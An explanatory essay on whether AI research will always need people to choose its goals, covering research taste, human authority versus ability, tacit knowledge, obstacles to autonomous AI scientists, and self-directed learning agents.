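# Whether AI research will always need people to choose its goals and problems

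## What it means to direct research

Directing research means deciding what to study, why, in what order, and when to stop. Execution is the rest of the work, such as writing code, building apparatus, running experiments, and recording results. For most of the history of science people did both, and there was little reason to ask whether a machine could take over one without the other. AI systems now do much of the execution in AI research. According to *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic's own research institute, the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase that May.

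Direction has moved to AI much less. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) cites a risk assessment of AI agents inside four leading laboratories, which found no sign that any of the four left its research agenda or budget to agents. People disagree about whether this will last. Many hold that however capable AI becomes, humans will have to tell it what to research and why. Others expect that agents with enough computing power will find, rank and pursue problems unaided. Part of the disagreement is verbal, because people use "need" in several senses and "direction" for quite different decisions.

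### Seven decisions in one project

A laboratory might want its language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to make fewer factual errors. This problem is common and still unsolved. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, compares them with three of the strongest models available, two of which guessed at almost every question they could not answer correctly. To work on the problem, somebody at the laboratory has to settle at least the following.

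| Decision | One answer the laboratory might give | Execution that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Users should be able to rely on what the model tells them | None yet |
| Research area | How models behave when they lack the answer | Collecting earlier work |
| Research question | Can a model learn to hold back the short factual answers it would get wrong, and only those? | Assembling test questions with known answers |
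| Approach | In training, score "I don't know" above a wrong answer | Writing the training code |
| Next experiment | Soften the penalty for wrong answers and train again | Running the job, grading the answers |
| When to stop | Two more failures, then try something else | Shutting down the runs, storing the records |
| What to report | Wrong answers as well as right ones, failed runs included | Drawing the charts, drafting the paper |

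The research area is the broad field or kind of problem in which someone looks for a question, and the research question is the specific one the study sets out to answer. All seven decisions count as direction, and the last column is execution. The line between direction and execution is less clear for choices about the approach. Choosing to score abstention in training instead of connecting the model to a search engine counts as direction because it determines which experiments come first. Few people would say the same of choosing how many examples the computer processes at a time, which a quick trial settles.

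Agreeing that factual errors are bad is not enough to settle the purpose of research, because which model is better depends on how heavily errors are penalised. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives figures for two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. One model declined to answer 52% of the time, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The other declined 1% of the time, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. Suppose a right answer earns one point, declining to answer earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses some fraction of a point. The second model scores higher only if that fraction is below about 0.04, because it gets 2 percentage points more right but 49 percentage points more wrong. Above about 0.85, both models score below zero, so a model that never answered would beat them.

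The test results do not give the fraction. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that it depends on the use. For example, inventing a meaning for an acronym does less harm than inventing a capacity limit for an elevator.

Choosing an area and a question narrows the research further. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) distinguishes errors that conflict with facts about the world from errors that conflict with a text the user has supplied, and its experiments concern short factual answers given without looking anything up. A laboratory whose customers mostly want summaries of their own contracts has to deal with the second kind of error, and even an excellent study of the first kind might help it very little.

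Once training starts, the choices become more technical but no more automatic. An obvious scoring rule gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong one. *KARL* (2026) reports that rules of this kind often drove models to abstain on every question. This is partly because a guess raises the expected score only if it has a better than even chance of being right, and a model early in its training can make few such guesses. A team whose model abstains on everything could soften the penalty, start again from a stronger model, or conclude that the approach is a dead end. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for abstaining could cut wrong answers without severely hurting performance, particularly in larger models. Giving up the first time a model abstains on everything may well be a mistake,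 then, but a team without that result would have to judge for itself.

Deciding which results to report also takes judgement. Kalai and colleagues tested a simple way to reduce errors: the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. On Google's Gemini 3 Pro, this lowered accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61, but when the researchers deducted a point for each error, it raised the score from 0.43 to 0.52. A laboratory that published only the accuracy figures would give readers a reason to drop the method.

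Automated research systems can take over some of the seven decisions and leave the others to people. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, observes that in earlier demonstrations humans chose the area at the start and picked which outputs to show at the end. In Fujimura's own system, a person described the area in one or two sentences, and an AI agent wrote the candidate questions and chose among them. This produces a self-set problem, meaning one that the system formulated and selected within whatever bounds it had. In Fujimura's view, people still direct the research by choosing the area, but that choice becomes "small, explicit and testable".

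### Taste, context and compute

Research taste is skill at choosing problems, designing experiments and judging results when no rule settles the choice. Kanke's definition also requires the judgement to come before anyone knows the outcome. It is easy to see in hindsight which experiment was worth running.

Experimental taste is the part of taste that researchers use after someone has chosen the problem. It consists of choosing experiments and drawing conclusions from them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests only this part. The strongest of the human experts recruited for comparison gave a good example of it by first measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignoring any single improvement smaller than that. In the running example, such a researcher would check whether a second identical training run gives the same one-point drop in wrong answers before counting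 the drop as an improvement.

To separate taste from programming skill, Jaffe and Sherburn divided the work between two roles. A Researcher, human or AI, describes an experiment in general terms and never touches the code. A Coder, always the same AI model, implements the experiment, runs it and writes a report. The Researcher reads the report and proposes the next experiment, and they repeat this until the budget runs out. When AI fills both roles, the process is an agentic loop, in which an AI system repeatedly proposes an action, carries it out and uses the result to decide what to do next. Each turn of the loop includes a decision about direction, but a small one, because the problem and the scoring are set outside the loop.

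The budget in that test is compute, the processing capacity available for running models and experiments. Researchers usually measure it in GPU hours. One GPU hour is an hour's use of one of the chips that do most AI calculation. Each Researcher in *TasteVal* had 40 hours on a single Nvidia H100. Good taste saves compute, and *TasteVal* measures taste by how much it saves. If the best expert needs 40 GPU hours to reach a certain score and a model needs 20, the model has a compute multiplier of 2. This measure works only because a computer can score each attempt within minutes. Tasks whose success can be checked quickly and automatically are called verifiable tasks. Making a model trustworthy is not a verifiable task until somebody decides what to measure.

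Taste also depends on context: what colleagues have tried, what failed, who needs the result and what the rules permit. At the laboratory, context might include an engineer's memory that last year's attempt produced a silent model, or a promise to customers that nobody will train on their conversations. A newcomer or an AI system with superb judgement but none of this background will propose some bad experiments, and it can be hard for others to tell whether the judgement or the background was missing.

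### A ladder of tasks

The Anthropic essay ranks work by how much is left for the employee to decide, an order that matches the work the company's employees are given as they gain experience. At the lowest level, someone else has specified the task, such as "The export button isn't working, please fix it." At the next level, the employee is given a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and designs the approach. At the highest level, the employee decides which problems are worth working on, as in "What should the team build next quarter?"

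The laboratory's project has the same levels. "Train the model with this scoring rule and send me the results" is an instruction at the lowest level. "Halve the wrong answers on this test without losing more than two points of accuracy" is at the middle level, and leaves the approach, the experiments and much of the decision about when to stop to whoever receives it. At the top level, someone asks whether to keep working on factual errors or use the same people and GPUs to make the model faster or harder to misuse. Experimental taste is enough for the middle level, but the top level also requires the rest of research taste and far more context.

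In Anthropic's assessment, Claude could match or outperform skilled people at a well-specified experiment, but large gaps remained in its judgement about which goals to choose. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), from an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, similarly found that agents did significant engineering work where progress was easy to verify but were much weaker at work that required strategic judgement. Choosing goals matters to Anthropic because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build more capable successors, which then do the same. That process cannot run without people as long as they have to choose the goals.

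An AI's autonomy on a task is separate from the task's height on this ladder. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a proposal from a research organisation that tracks AI progress, divides the work of a frontier laboratory into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 by how far AI has automated it. At 3, the AI does large parts of the task but a human still makes the decisions; at 4, it leads from a high-level request and a human approves the output; at 5, it works with little or no human involvement. A system could score 5 for monitoring training runs and 1 for deciding whether a training method deserves a larger trial. The average score could therefore be high even if people still made every important choice.

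### Three senses of "need"

Someone who says that research needs human direction may mean one of three things, any of which can be true of a laboratory when the other two are false. The first is a claim about ability, that AI would choose worse than people. The second is a claim about authority, that a person entitled to decide must decide, whoever would choose best. The third is that what is worth knowing depends on what people care about, so the value that any choice of research aims at comes from human concerns.

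Suppose the system has to choose between two training methods, one of which will turn out to give more right answers and fewer wrong ones. That method is better no matter how much a mistake matters. Suppose too that the laboratory has no rule reserving the choice for staff. If the system keeps picking the worse method and an experienced researcher would not, the laboratory needs the researcher only for her ability, and a more capable system would remove that need.

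Suppose the system has excellent judgement and recommends the better method. Every colleague who looks at the evidence agrees, but the training run would occupy a quarter of the laboratory's GPUs for a month. Even if the system has never been wrong, the research director has to approve the run because she answers for the budget. She holds formal authority, the recognised right to make the decision. Effective authority is actual influence over what happens, whoever holds that right. A director who signs every proposal without reading it keeps her formal authority but gives up most of her effective authority.

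The third sense still applies when the other two do not. Suppose the system can predict perfectly what each scoring rule will produce, and the director leaves the choice entirely to it. One rule will yield something like OpenAI's cautious model and the other something like the guessing one. The system can't work out which to prefer from its predictions alone, because that depends on how much a wrong answer hurts the people who receive it. It could ask them or study their complaints. Either way, it needs people as the source of the answer, but no person has to make the decision. Those who argue from human values to human control tend to overlook this distinction.

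Experiments can also confuse these senses. *IdeaTaste* (2026) measures how closely the research that AI agents propose matches what human research communities went on to do. A poor match might mean that the agents judge badly or merely that they would pursue other things, and *IdeaTaste* does not claim that the community chose well. In a separate study, experts who did not know where the proposals came from rated the unmatched AI proposals as less feasible and less likely to succeed than unmatched human papers. This suggests that the agents are less capable, whether or not their preferences also differ.

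### Needing people now and needing them always

Anthropic's claim that research taste is a human advantage "for now" is about the present, so a good test today could confirm or refute it. The answer may differ between parts of taste. In Jaffe and Sherburn's test, the best model already used compute more efficiently than the experts did on fixed problems, but the test did not cover choosing the problem.

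The claim that AI systems will always lack the ability to choose research goals and problems requires a reason why no later system could acquire that ability. A list of today's failures does not provide one. Anthropic's essay leaves open whether taste is one more capability that AI systems will acquire in time, or whether more data and compute cannot produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one.

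Whether people will always have authority over research depends mainly on policy. A laboratory or legislature can require human approval for as long as it likes, however good AI systems become, and can drop the requirement while the systems are still poor. The claim about value is the most likely to remain true, because better prediction does not weaken it. It also requires the least human involvement. A laboratory could satisfy it by consulting its users occasionally while leaving all seven decisions to the machine.

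## The argument that people will always have to set goals and supply context

People who argue that research will always need human direction draw on four premises, alone or together: every machine's objective came from somebody who built or instructed it; a question matters only because it matters to people; whoever makes a decision should be able to answer for it; and researchers know things about their work that they cannot write down. Each premise has some merit, but it takes further argument to get from any of them to the conclusion that people will always choose the problems.

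### Where a system's goals come from

The best-known successes of AI in science fit the first premise well. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) points to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and GNoME, which proposed 2.2 million crystal structures. AlphaFold solved a problem that scientists had formally stated decades earlier, and GNoME searched for crystals using a measure of stability that people had picked. MatterGen generates materials with whatever property the user specifies, but the user still has to decide whether batteries most need a material that conducts better or one that factories can make.

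Defenders of the premise extend it to future systems. A program that looked for its own problems would still judge them by some standard, and that standard would come from its training or its instructions. That is probably true, but the program could still choose problems that no person had picked. Suppose the director of the laboratory with the error-prone model tells a very capable system only to "make our models more trustworthy." Everything the system does next traces back to her instruction. But the instruction doesn't specify whether to work on factual errors or flattery, and if the system decides to study how models misreport long contracts, she did not pick that question.

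People's goals have origins too. A doctoral student may be interested in disease because a parent was sick, and may have learned her standards of evidence from a supervisor, but she still chose her thesis topic if neither of them told her what it should be. Even if she can reject what others taught her and a machine cannot reject its objective, that difference affects whether she could leave medicine for law. The dispute here is over who picks the problems within medicine.

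When a person gives an exact instruction, that person does choose the problem. A system told to maximise one measured property of a material has to search for a solution but has very little left to choose. Most real instructions are less exact than that but more exact than the director's sentence, and only experiments can show how strongly a single sentence affects what a system proposes. Bisht and colleagues don't treat the human origin of objectives as a permanent barrier. They argue that anyone building an autonomous AI scientist must train it to select problems without outside help.

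### Important to whom?

Tan (2025), in *The Mirage of Autonomous AI Scientists*, argues that science has no value in itself, that most species assign it none, and that what people study or call a breakthrough reflects human priorities and needs. In Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (January 2026), David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute argues that science depends on the values and biases of the researchers who do it, and that a predictive model captures only a small part of that practice.

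The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi had already made the point about problems in general in *Problem Solving* (1957). In his view, something is a problem only if it "puzzles and worries somebody". A chess problem means nothing to a chimpanzee, and a great master may see the answer at once, so only a player of about the right strength finds it absorbing.

Polanyi also observed that an outsider can recognise what would be a problem for somebody else. The psychologist Wolfgang Köhler devised tasks that some of his chimpanzees could solve with effort and others usually could not, and crossword editors keep supplying readers with puzzles of even difficulty. Köhler and the editors could choose suitable problems without being puzzled themselves. Polanyi's examples concern difficulty, but importance seems to work the same way. A doctor can choose a good question about a disease she will never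 have, because she knows what it does to her patients. If importance does work this way, the value premise requires only a chooser who knows what people care about.

The Transmitter's 2026 essay on neuroscience and AI, *Mass-produced science is coming. What happens to scientists?*, predicts that people will steer research only until AI is better than they are at knowing which questions people want answered.

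The best reply comes from Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*. They assume that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than people at the core tasks of science, and for the sake of argument they also grant that it understands human values perfectly. They still deny that it could settle what to study. Following the philosopher Philip Kitcher, they hold that communities work out what is significant by deliberating, and that values are not fixed facts to be discovered. They compare this to an election, where an AI's prediction would not replace the vote even if it were certain to be right, because the winner's authority comes from citizens having voted.

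This is a good argument against replacing deliberation with prediction. If a perfect forecast replaced an election, the same candidate would take office but would lack the legitimacy a vote confers. Likewise, a system that perfectly foresaw what a community would decide to study would study the same things. The community would lose its say, which is a serious loss to anyone who thinks people should govern their own affairs, but the research could still go on and would not necessarily be worse. Heidari and Mohseni accept that scientists and funders already choose most questions with little input from the people affected. They reasonably take this as a reason to widen deliberation, but it also means that research can continue for a long time without it.

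The analogy also covers only some research decisions. Voters choose a government but leave nearly all of its decisions to others, and Heidari and Mohseni allow communities to delegate routine research choices too. Public deliberation might establish that wrong medical answers matter more than slow ones, but it is unlikely to settle whether to study abstention or retrieval first.

Experts who deliberate also don't always recognise what will turn out to matter. Bisht and colleagues recall that in 1982 Dan Shechtman saw a diffraction pattern with fivefold symmetry, which the accepted theory ruled out for periodic crystals. Other scientists were hostile to the finding for several years, and Shechtman received a Nobel prize for it 29 years after the observation. Bisht and colleagues argue that a model trained on the literature of the time would probably have discarded the pattern, but a committee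 of crystallographers might well have discarded it too.

The argument still shows that any person or AI that chooses research goals has to keep consulting people, because their values change as they argue and learn. A system that asked people what they wanted only once would gradually stop serving them.

### People in charge

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told MIT Technology Review in March 2026 that "you still want people in charge and setting the goals", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*. He was describing OpenAI's plan for an "AI Researcher" by March 2028, a group of AI agents that can tackle complex problems independently. He then predicted something like a whole research laboratory inside a data centre.

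Pachocki's remark is about what people should want, rather than what AI will be able to do. He did say in the same interview that current models were not good enough to design a complex system unsupervised, but he was judging the models of March 2026. His remark about goals is part of a forecast of far more capable systems, and there he gives no reason why they would choose badly. The remark also doesn't specify how many people would be in charge, so it is compatible with a laboratory where three people set the goals for a million agents. Pachocki expected a handful of people to do work that once took a huge organisation, and called the resulting concentration of power in some ways unprecedented.

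Other predictions of a lasting human role are vaguer. Undark quotes Sakana AI, a company that builds automated research systems, as saying that scientists will "move up the food chain". Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Undark that people would still have a role alongside extremely capable AI scientists, but added that this was "not entirely clear".

Tan argues for keeping people in charge. Time, attention and money are limited, so research largely consists of deciding where they go. Even if AI becomes effective at some of these decisions, nobody can hold it accountable for them. Heidari and Mohseni agree that today's systems can't be held accountable, because they have no reputation to lose and no profession can sanction them, although the systems' developers can be.

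But a person can answer for a choice without making it, as a research director does by signing proposals unread. Heidari and Mohseni try to close this gap by asking that a named researcher answer for every research question, endorse it for reasons she can state, and have real power to reject what the AI proposes. They ask for this partly because no outsider can tell whether a person "chose" a question that an AI had ranked first. Having to give reasons makes rubber-stamping harder, but it would work less well if the AI supplied excellent reasons with each proposal, since the researcher could quickly learn them and repeat them sincerely.

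Heidari and Mohseni also accept that their conclusion may not hold forever. Communities decide who counts as a member and who can bear responsibility, and they have changed their minds about both before. If AI systems could one day answer for their claims as scientists do, Heidari and Mohseni would let the wider community decide how to share the direction of research with them. One of their reasons for human direction is that people provide a check on AI that does not itself rely on AI. This reason would weigh less if researchers could make AI pursue the aims people intend and verify that they had done so, but the appeal to self-determination would weigh as much as before.

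A norm also binds only those who accept it. Heidari and Mohseni address universities, funders and journals, and they acknowledge that the companies building AI are not bound by the scientific community's norms in the same way. Whoever owns the computers can enforce a preference without convincing anyone that it is legitimate.

### What researchers know but cannot say

The fourth premise is about ability, and Polanyi is again the authority usually cited for it. Polanyi (1962) wrote in *Tacit Knowing* that "there are things that we know but cannot tell." A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to explain how. A medical student can memorise the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but has to learn to recognise the disease at the bedside, under a teacher's guidance.

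Polanyi explained this by distinguishing what people attend to from what they rely on while doing so. A batsman attends to the ball and relies on a sense of the bat. If he looks at the bat instead, he misses. Someone who repeats the word "table" twenty times while listening to its sound finds that it loses its meaning. People can use these details only while attending to the whole, which is why they are so bad at listing them. Written rules can help a learner, but applying them takes a skill that the rules don't contain.

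Choosing a problem requires difficult judgments before the answer is known. In *Problem Solving*, Polanyi describes an investigator who has to judge whether a solution exists and is within reach, how her ability and that of her collaborators compare with the difficulty, and whether the answer will be worth the talent, labour and money it will take. He thought that scientists make these judgments fairly reliably. In a passage from *The Tacit Dimension*, reproduced in the blog post *more Meno*, he describes seeing a problem as sensing that particulars nobody has yet understood will cohere. *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (Polanyi, 1966) concludes that no rules can account for how a researcher finds a good idea for starting an inquiry.

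Some philosophers doubt that recognising a problem requires tacit knowledge. Polanyi drew on a puzzle from Plato's *Meno*: if you know what you are looking for, there is no problem, and if you don't, you cannot expect to find it. *Polanyi on the Meno Paradox*, a paper that Cambridge University Press put online in 2022, argues that one can escape the puzzle without appealing to tacit knowledge. One of Polanyi's own examples suggests how. A person doing a crossword does not know the missing word, but she can search for it because she knows its length and has a clue to its meaning.

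Even if Polanyi was right, the argument applies to machines only if they need explicit rules, and systems that learn from examples do not. Programs now recognise faces, one of Polanyi's favourite examples of tacit skill, although nobody has written down how to do it. Polanyi's account of where such skills come from resembles machine learning. In one illusion, a boy in a distorted room looks taller than a man. Polanyi attributed this to the combined influence of thousands of ordinary rooms that the viewer has seen and mostly forgotten, and noted that people who have seen fewer such rooms are less easily fooled. He considered scientific discovery no more mysterious than perception. He knew of the idea that a machine could learn by keeping whatever works in a series of random trials, but in 1957 he expressly set it aside.

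A more practical version of the premise still holds. A student picks up tacit skill by working beside people who have it, but an AI system trained on documents gets only what somebody recorded, and laboratories record little of what their members learn by practice.

### Four obstacles in the natural sciences

Bisht and colleagues build on this point but limit their case to the natural sciences. They do not dispute claims of autonomous discovery in mathematics, where software can check a proof in seconds. (Checking a proof does not show that the theorem was worth proving, so even there the problem still has to be chosen.) Their running example is the search for a solid electrolyte, a material that would carry lithium ions through a battery in place of the usual liquid.

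The first obstacle is the McNamara fallacy, named after the American defence secretary Robert McNamara, which is the tendency to measure what is easy to measure and end up treating everything else as unimportant. Computers can estimate how well a material conducts ions much more easily than whether a factory could make it or a recycler recover it, so conductivity becomes the goal. Bisht and colleagues cite an analysis of 41.3 million papers by Hao and colleagues, which found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, but that the adoption of AI shrank the range of topics studied by 4.63%. This is a warning about AI in science, but human scientists chose those topics, so it is evidence against the judgement of people surrounded by convenient tools at least as much as against a machine's.

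The second obstacle is what publications leave out. Papers on solid electrolytes seldom mention that a standard recipe tends to produce impurities, or that several groups tried a family of materials and gave up on it without reporting it. Bisht and colleagues illustrate the value of such knowledge with a 2016 experiment in which Raccuglia and colleagues trained a model on unpublished failed attempts at chemical synthesis. The conditions the model selected for making new vanadium selenites, a class of crystalline compounds, worked better than those chosen by experienced chemists. The missing records therefore matter a great deal, but a machine was able to use them once people supplied them.

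The third obstacle arises in training, because developers adjust language models towards the answers that human raters prefer, and raters tend to prefer what is familiar. Bisht and colleagues tested whether models' ideas converge by giving 12 leading models from four companies 50 papers on materials science and 52 on biology, and having each model propose ten new hypotheses per paper. They then scored how similar the hypotheses were in meaning, with higher scores for more similar pairs. On the materials papers, hypotheses from different companies' models scored 0.64 on average, against 0.72 for repeated answers from a single model. On the biology papers, the figures were 0.69 and 0.76. Taking ten hypotheses from ten different models instead of all ten from one raised the effective number of distinct ideas only from 2.9 to 3.6 in materials science, and from 2.6 to 3.1 in biology.

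That is a small gain from consulting nine more models. But the comparison was only between models, so it does not show whether ten scientists who had read the same paper would have differed more. It also does not isolate the cause. Bisht and colleagues say only that the result is consistent with an effect of preference training.

The last obstacle is that most tests of scientific AI require a single answer and never feed the result of a physical experiment back to the system. Longer investigations reveal problems that these tests miss. In more than 25,000 runs by AI agents across eight fields, reported by Ríos-García and colleagues and cited by Bisht and colleagues, the agents ignored evidence in 68% of cases and revised a belief after a refutation in only 26%. GNoME shows the gap between computation and the laboratory. It proposed 2.2 million crystal structures, of which scientists had independently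 made 736 by the time its results appeared. The number is small partly because synthesis is slow, but a later review found that the overwhelming majority of the proposals it examined failed on novelty, feasibility or usefulness.

Bisht and colleagues argue that larger models and better software around them will not remove these obstacles, because models cannot learn from more published successes what they would learn from unpublished failures. They may be right about that. They do not claim that AI scientists are impossible, and they propose ways to address each obstacle.

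| Obstacle | What Bisht and colleagues propose |
|---|---|
| Choosing what is easy to measure | Train models on public reviews of papers and grant proposals, where experts explain what is worth doing |
| Missing knowledge of practice and failure | Film laboratory work with expert commentary; publish negative results; register every AI-generated hypothesis before testing it |
| Ideas that converge | Train models to match the full range of experts' answers instead of the consensus |
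| No feedback from experiments | Use scientific simulators to check answers during training; give systems a lasting record of beliefs that new results can change |

Some of these repairs would be expensive, and some depend on journals and funders changing what they reward, but none requires a discovery that anyone has reason to think impossible. The argument therefore supports the claim that people are still needed to set goals and supply context better than the claim that they always will be.

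### One researcher's judgement, written down

Having the information on file may not be enough. *SciΠvot* (2026), a test of judgement in automated research, starts from the observation that human scientists currently diagnose errors and steer experiments back to the research question. Engineers could write a rule for each mistake they see, but models follow instructions less reliably as the list grows, and the extra text can make them worse at the task. A useful record therefore has to supply the relevant part when the model needs it.

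Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, built such a record and ran an automated research programme with and without it. The programme studied how a simulated four-legged robot can learn to cross a room full of obstacles. The robot trained at one obstacle density and was then tested at six densities, from sparse to very crowded. Its score was the average percentage of successful crossings, with extra weight on the crowded rooms.

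The record, called kkanbu, holds one researcher's views about what makes research good, stored as 54 linked statements. Each includes a reason and a number for how confident the researcher is. One is that a score nobody can explain is not a real result. The researcher stated twelve of the views outright. The other 42 came from interviews in which a language model looked for gaps in the record, asked about them and kept asking follow-up questions. The researcher had not written these views in advance but approved them on seeing them. So at least some of what experts leave unsaid can be put into words.

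AI agents worked on eleven parallel lines of research. Before each experiment, they had to write down a prediction and what would refute it, and they could not change either afterwards. In one version of the programme, agents consulted the record when searching the literature, choosing the next experiment, examining the results and deciding which open question to take up. In the other version, agents made these decisions themselves, using a project description that both versions shared.

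| | With the record | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 45 | 34 |
| Completed experiments that refuted their own hypothesis | 20 of 27 | 19 of 27 |
| Best newly trained controller | 88.48 | 90.96 |
| Experiments that adjusted a trained controller while in use | 5 | 0 |
| Best score from such an adjustment | 92.43 | none |

The best newly trained controller came from the version without the record. Two attempts to improve a controller that learned by imitation had failed. When the agents analysed the failures, they found that its teacher, the program it was imitating, never stepped sideways in about 8.65 million recorded moments. They rewrote the teacher so that it would brake and sidestep, then trained the same controller again and got 90.96, against a starting score of 78.72. This also bears on the origin premise, because people had set the goal and the scoring, but the agents worked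 out for themselves that the teacher was the problem.

The record changed which approaches the agents tried. The researcher had named four ways to make a robot robust, including adjusting a controller while it is in use, and only the agents with the record tried that one. They added a filter that slows the robot when something is in its path. This raised one controller's score from 87.54 to 92.43, although Zhang and colleagues chose the filter's setting using the same test that produced the score. The agents with the record also passed lessons between lines of research. Without the record, seven lines separately worked out what was wrong with the teacher before one of them acted on it. This advantage is harder to credit to the researcher's written views, because Zhang and colleagues froze the record before the run, and news of a failure presumably reached it along with the agents' questions.

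The record also had drawbacks. Some of the ideas it favoured led to the most expensive failures, its numerical predictions were routinely wrong, and its hypotheses held up no more often than those of the unaided agents. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it gave direction but did not raise the scores.

Even that conclusion is tentative. A different researcher operated each version, which may explain some of the contrast. The shared description already contained the core of the researcher's taste, including the demand for explanations and the weight on crowded rooms, so the comparison shows what the record adds for agents that already have much of the context. Zhang and colleagues planned to give the second version a plain written summary of the same views but never did, so it is unknown whether a page of text would have worked as well. The researcher didn't personally answer the agents' questions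 in either version, so it is also unknown how closely answers drawn from the record match what a person would have said.

The study shows that a person can convey enough judgement in writing to change what an automated programme investigates. It is weaker evidence about the knowledge that Bisht and colleagues worry about, such as a chemist's sense that a curve looks wrong. That sense leaves no digital record, whereas every failure of a simulated robot is recorded in full.

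### Which premises support "always"

The premise that people must supply context gives the weakest support for the claim that they will always be needed. People now have to supply knowledge that laboratories never recorded, but archives of failed experiments and patient interviewers can provide some of it. A system that ran its own experiments would also gain experience that no person had given it. Polanyi's argument would rule this out only if machines could not learn from practice.

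The arguments from origin and value do support "always", but for a weaker conclusion than their proponents usually want. The purposes of AI systems may always trace back to people, even after several generations of systems have designed one another. A funder could accept that, and accept that people must still be consulted, without ever choosing a research question again.

The authority premise is the only one that requires a person to make the decision however good AI becomes. Heidari and Mohseni's appeal to self-determination does not weaken as models improve, so it is stronger than any argument from current failures. But it is an argument that people should keep choosing, and they acknowledge that human judgement can be slow, biased or captured by narrow interests. To support the prediction that people always will choose, someone would have to show that laboratories and governments will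 keep insisting on it even when they would get better results without it.

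## How an AI system can set its own problems

To set its own problems, a system needs a source of candidate problems and a way to rank them. Engineers have built both in several ways. One simulated robot arm practises whatever it is getting better at, and some language-model systems search the literature for questions that earlier papers left open. People always decide part of this in advance, but how much they decide varies widely.

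### Practising whatever is improving

Researchers call an agent autotelic if it generates its own goals and learns to reach them. Its designers must give it a reason to prefer one goal to another. An early proposal was to reward surprise, so that the agent would seek out whatever it could not yet predict. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) explains that such an agent can get stuck watching random noise, such as television static, because noise never becomes predictable. The remedy was to reward improvement instead of surprise. According to the survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), researchers in the 1990s rewarded agents for getting better at prediction, and from 2007 some rewarded them for getting better at skills.

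Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2018), in *CURIOUS*, applied the idea to a simulated robot arm with two cubes on a table in front of it. The arm could practise reaching a point, pushing a cube, picking a cube up and placing it, or stacking one cube on the other. The researchers also added goals that it could never achieve, such as pushing a cube beyond its reach. In about one attempt in ten, the agent tested itself. Its competence at a goal was the share of its latest tests that succeeded, and its learning progress was the change in that share:

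*learning progress = recent competence − earlier competence*

The agent used this to decide what to practise next. It made a fraction ε of its choices at random among the N goals, and the rest in proportion to the size of the learning progress, ignoring whether it was positive or negative:

*chance of choosing a goal = ε/N + (1 − ε) × |its learning progress| ÷ (the sum of |learning progress| over all goals)*

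Suppose the agent has tested itself twenty times on each of five goals and makes a fifth of its choices at random (ε = 0.2).

| Goal | Successes in the first ten tests | Successes in the last ten | Learning progress | Chance of being chosen next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a point | 10 | 10 | 0 | 4% |
| Push a cube that is out of reach | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4% |
| Push a cube that also moves at random | 5 | 5 | 0 | 4% |
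| Pick up a cube and place it | 2 | 6 | 0.4 | 68% |
| Stack the cubes | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 20% |

The agent has mastered the first goal and can never achieve the second, so both score zero. The third shows why progress is a better guide than difficulty. An agent that looked for goals of medium difficulty would keep returning to the randomly moving cube, because it succeeds half the time, but it has nothing more to learn there. (With only ten tests, luck would often look like progress, so a real agent needs more tests.) Because the score ignores the sign of the change, the agent also returns to goals it is getting worse at. If its successes at reaching a point fell from ten to seven, that goal would score 0.3 and the agent would practise it again.

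Colas and colleagues fixed the kinds of goal and wrote a test of success for each. The agent chose a kind of goal, then picked a random target within it. It could not add a new kind of goal, such as building an arch. Learning progress also measures only the agent's own improvement. A robot can make rapid progress on something that every other robot can already do, whereas research is supposed to discover what nobody knows.

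Self-testing becomes too slow when there are thousands of goals. In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to predict how often it would succeed at a goal from the goal's wording, so that practice on one goal also updated its estimates for similar ones. In a small text-based world, their agent mastered every goal, which earlier methods did only when experts had first sorted the goals into groups. But MAGELLAN still assumes that past progress predicts future progress, though a dull exercise can be worth doing for what it makes possible later.

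In *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026) asked a language model which tasks would help a learner with later ones, and combined its answers with measurements of the learner's progress. Across 256 goals in the game Craftax, the benefit ranged from slightly faster learning to larger gains that lasted until the end of training, depending on how the learner carried skills from one task to another. Designers who use language models in this way often assume that the models have absorbed a sense of what is interesting from human writing. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) tested this assumption by comparing models' choices with people's, and found that they differed.

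### Goals for a simulated laboratory, and for none

*The Artificial Experimentalist* (Cvjetko, Hartl and colleagues, 2026) brought autotelic agents closer to science. Its agent, CARL, intervenes in Lenia, a simulation in which simple local rules produce patterns that look alive. Biologists and physicists study such systems because their results are hard to predict from the rules. The researchers were interested in solitons, compact patterns that persist and often move across the grid.

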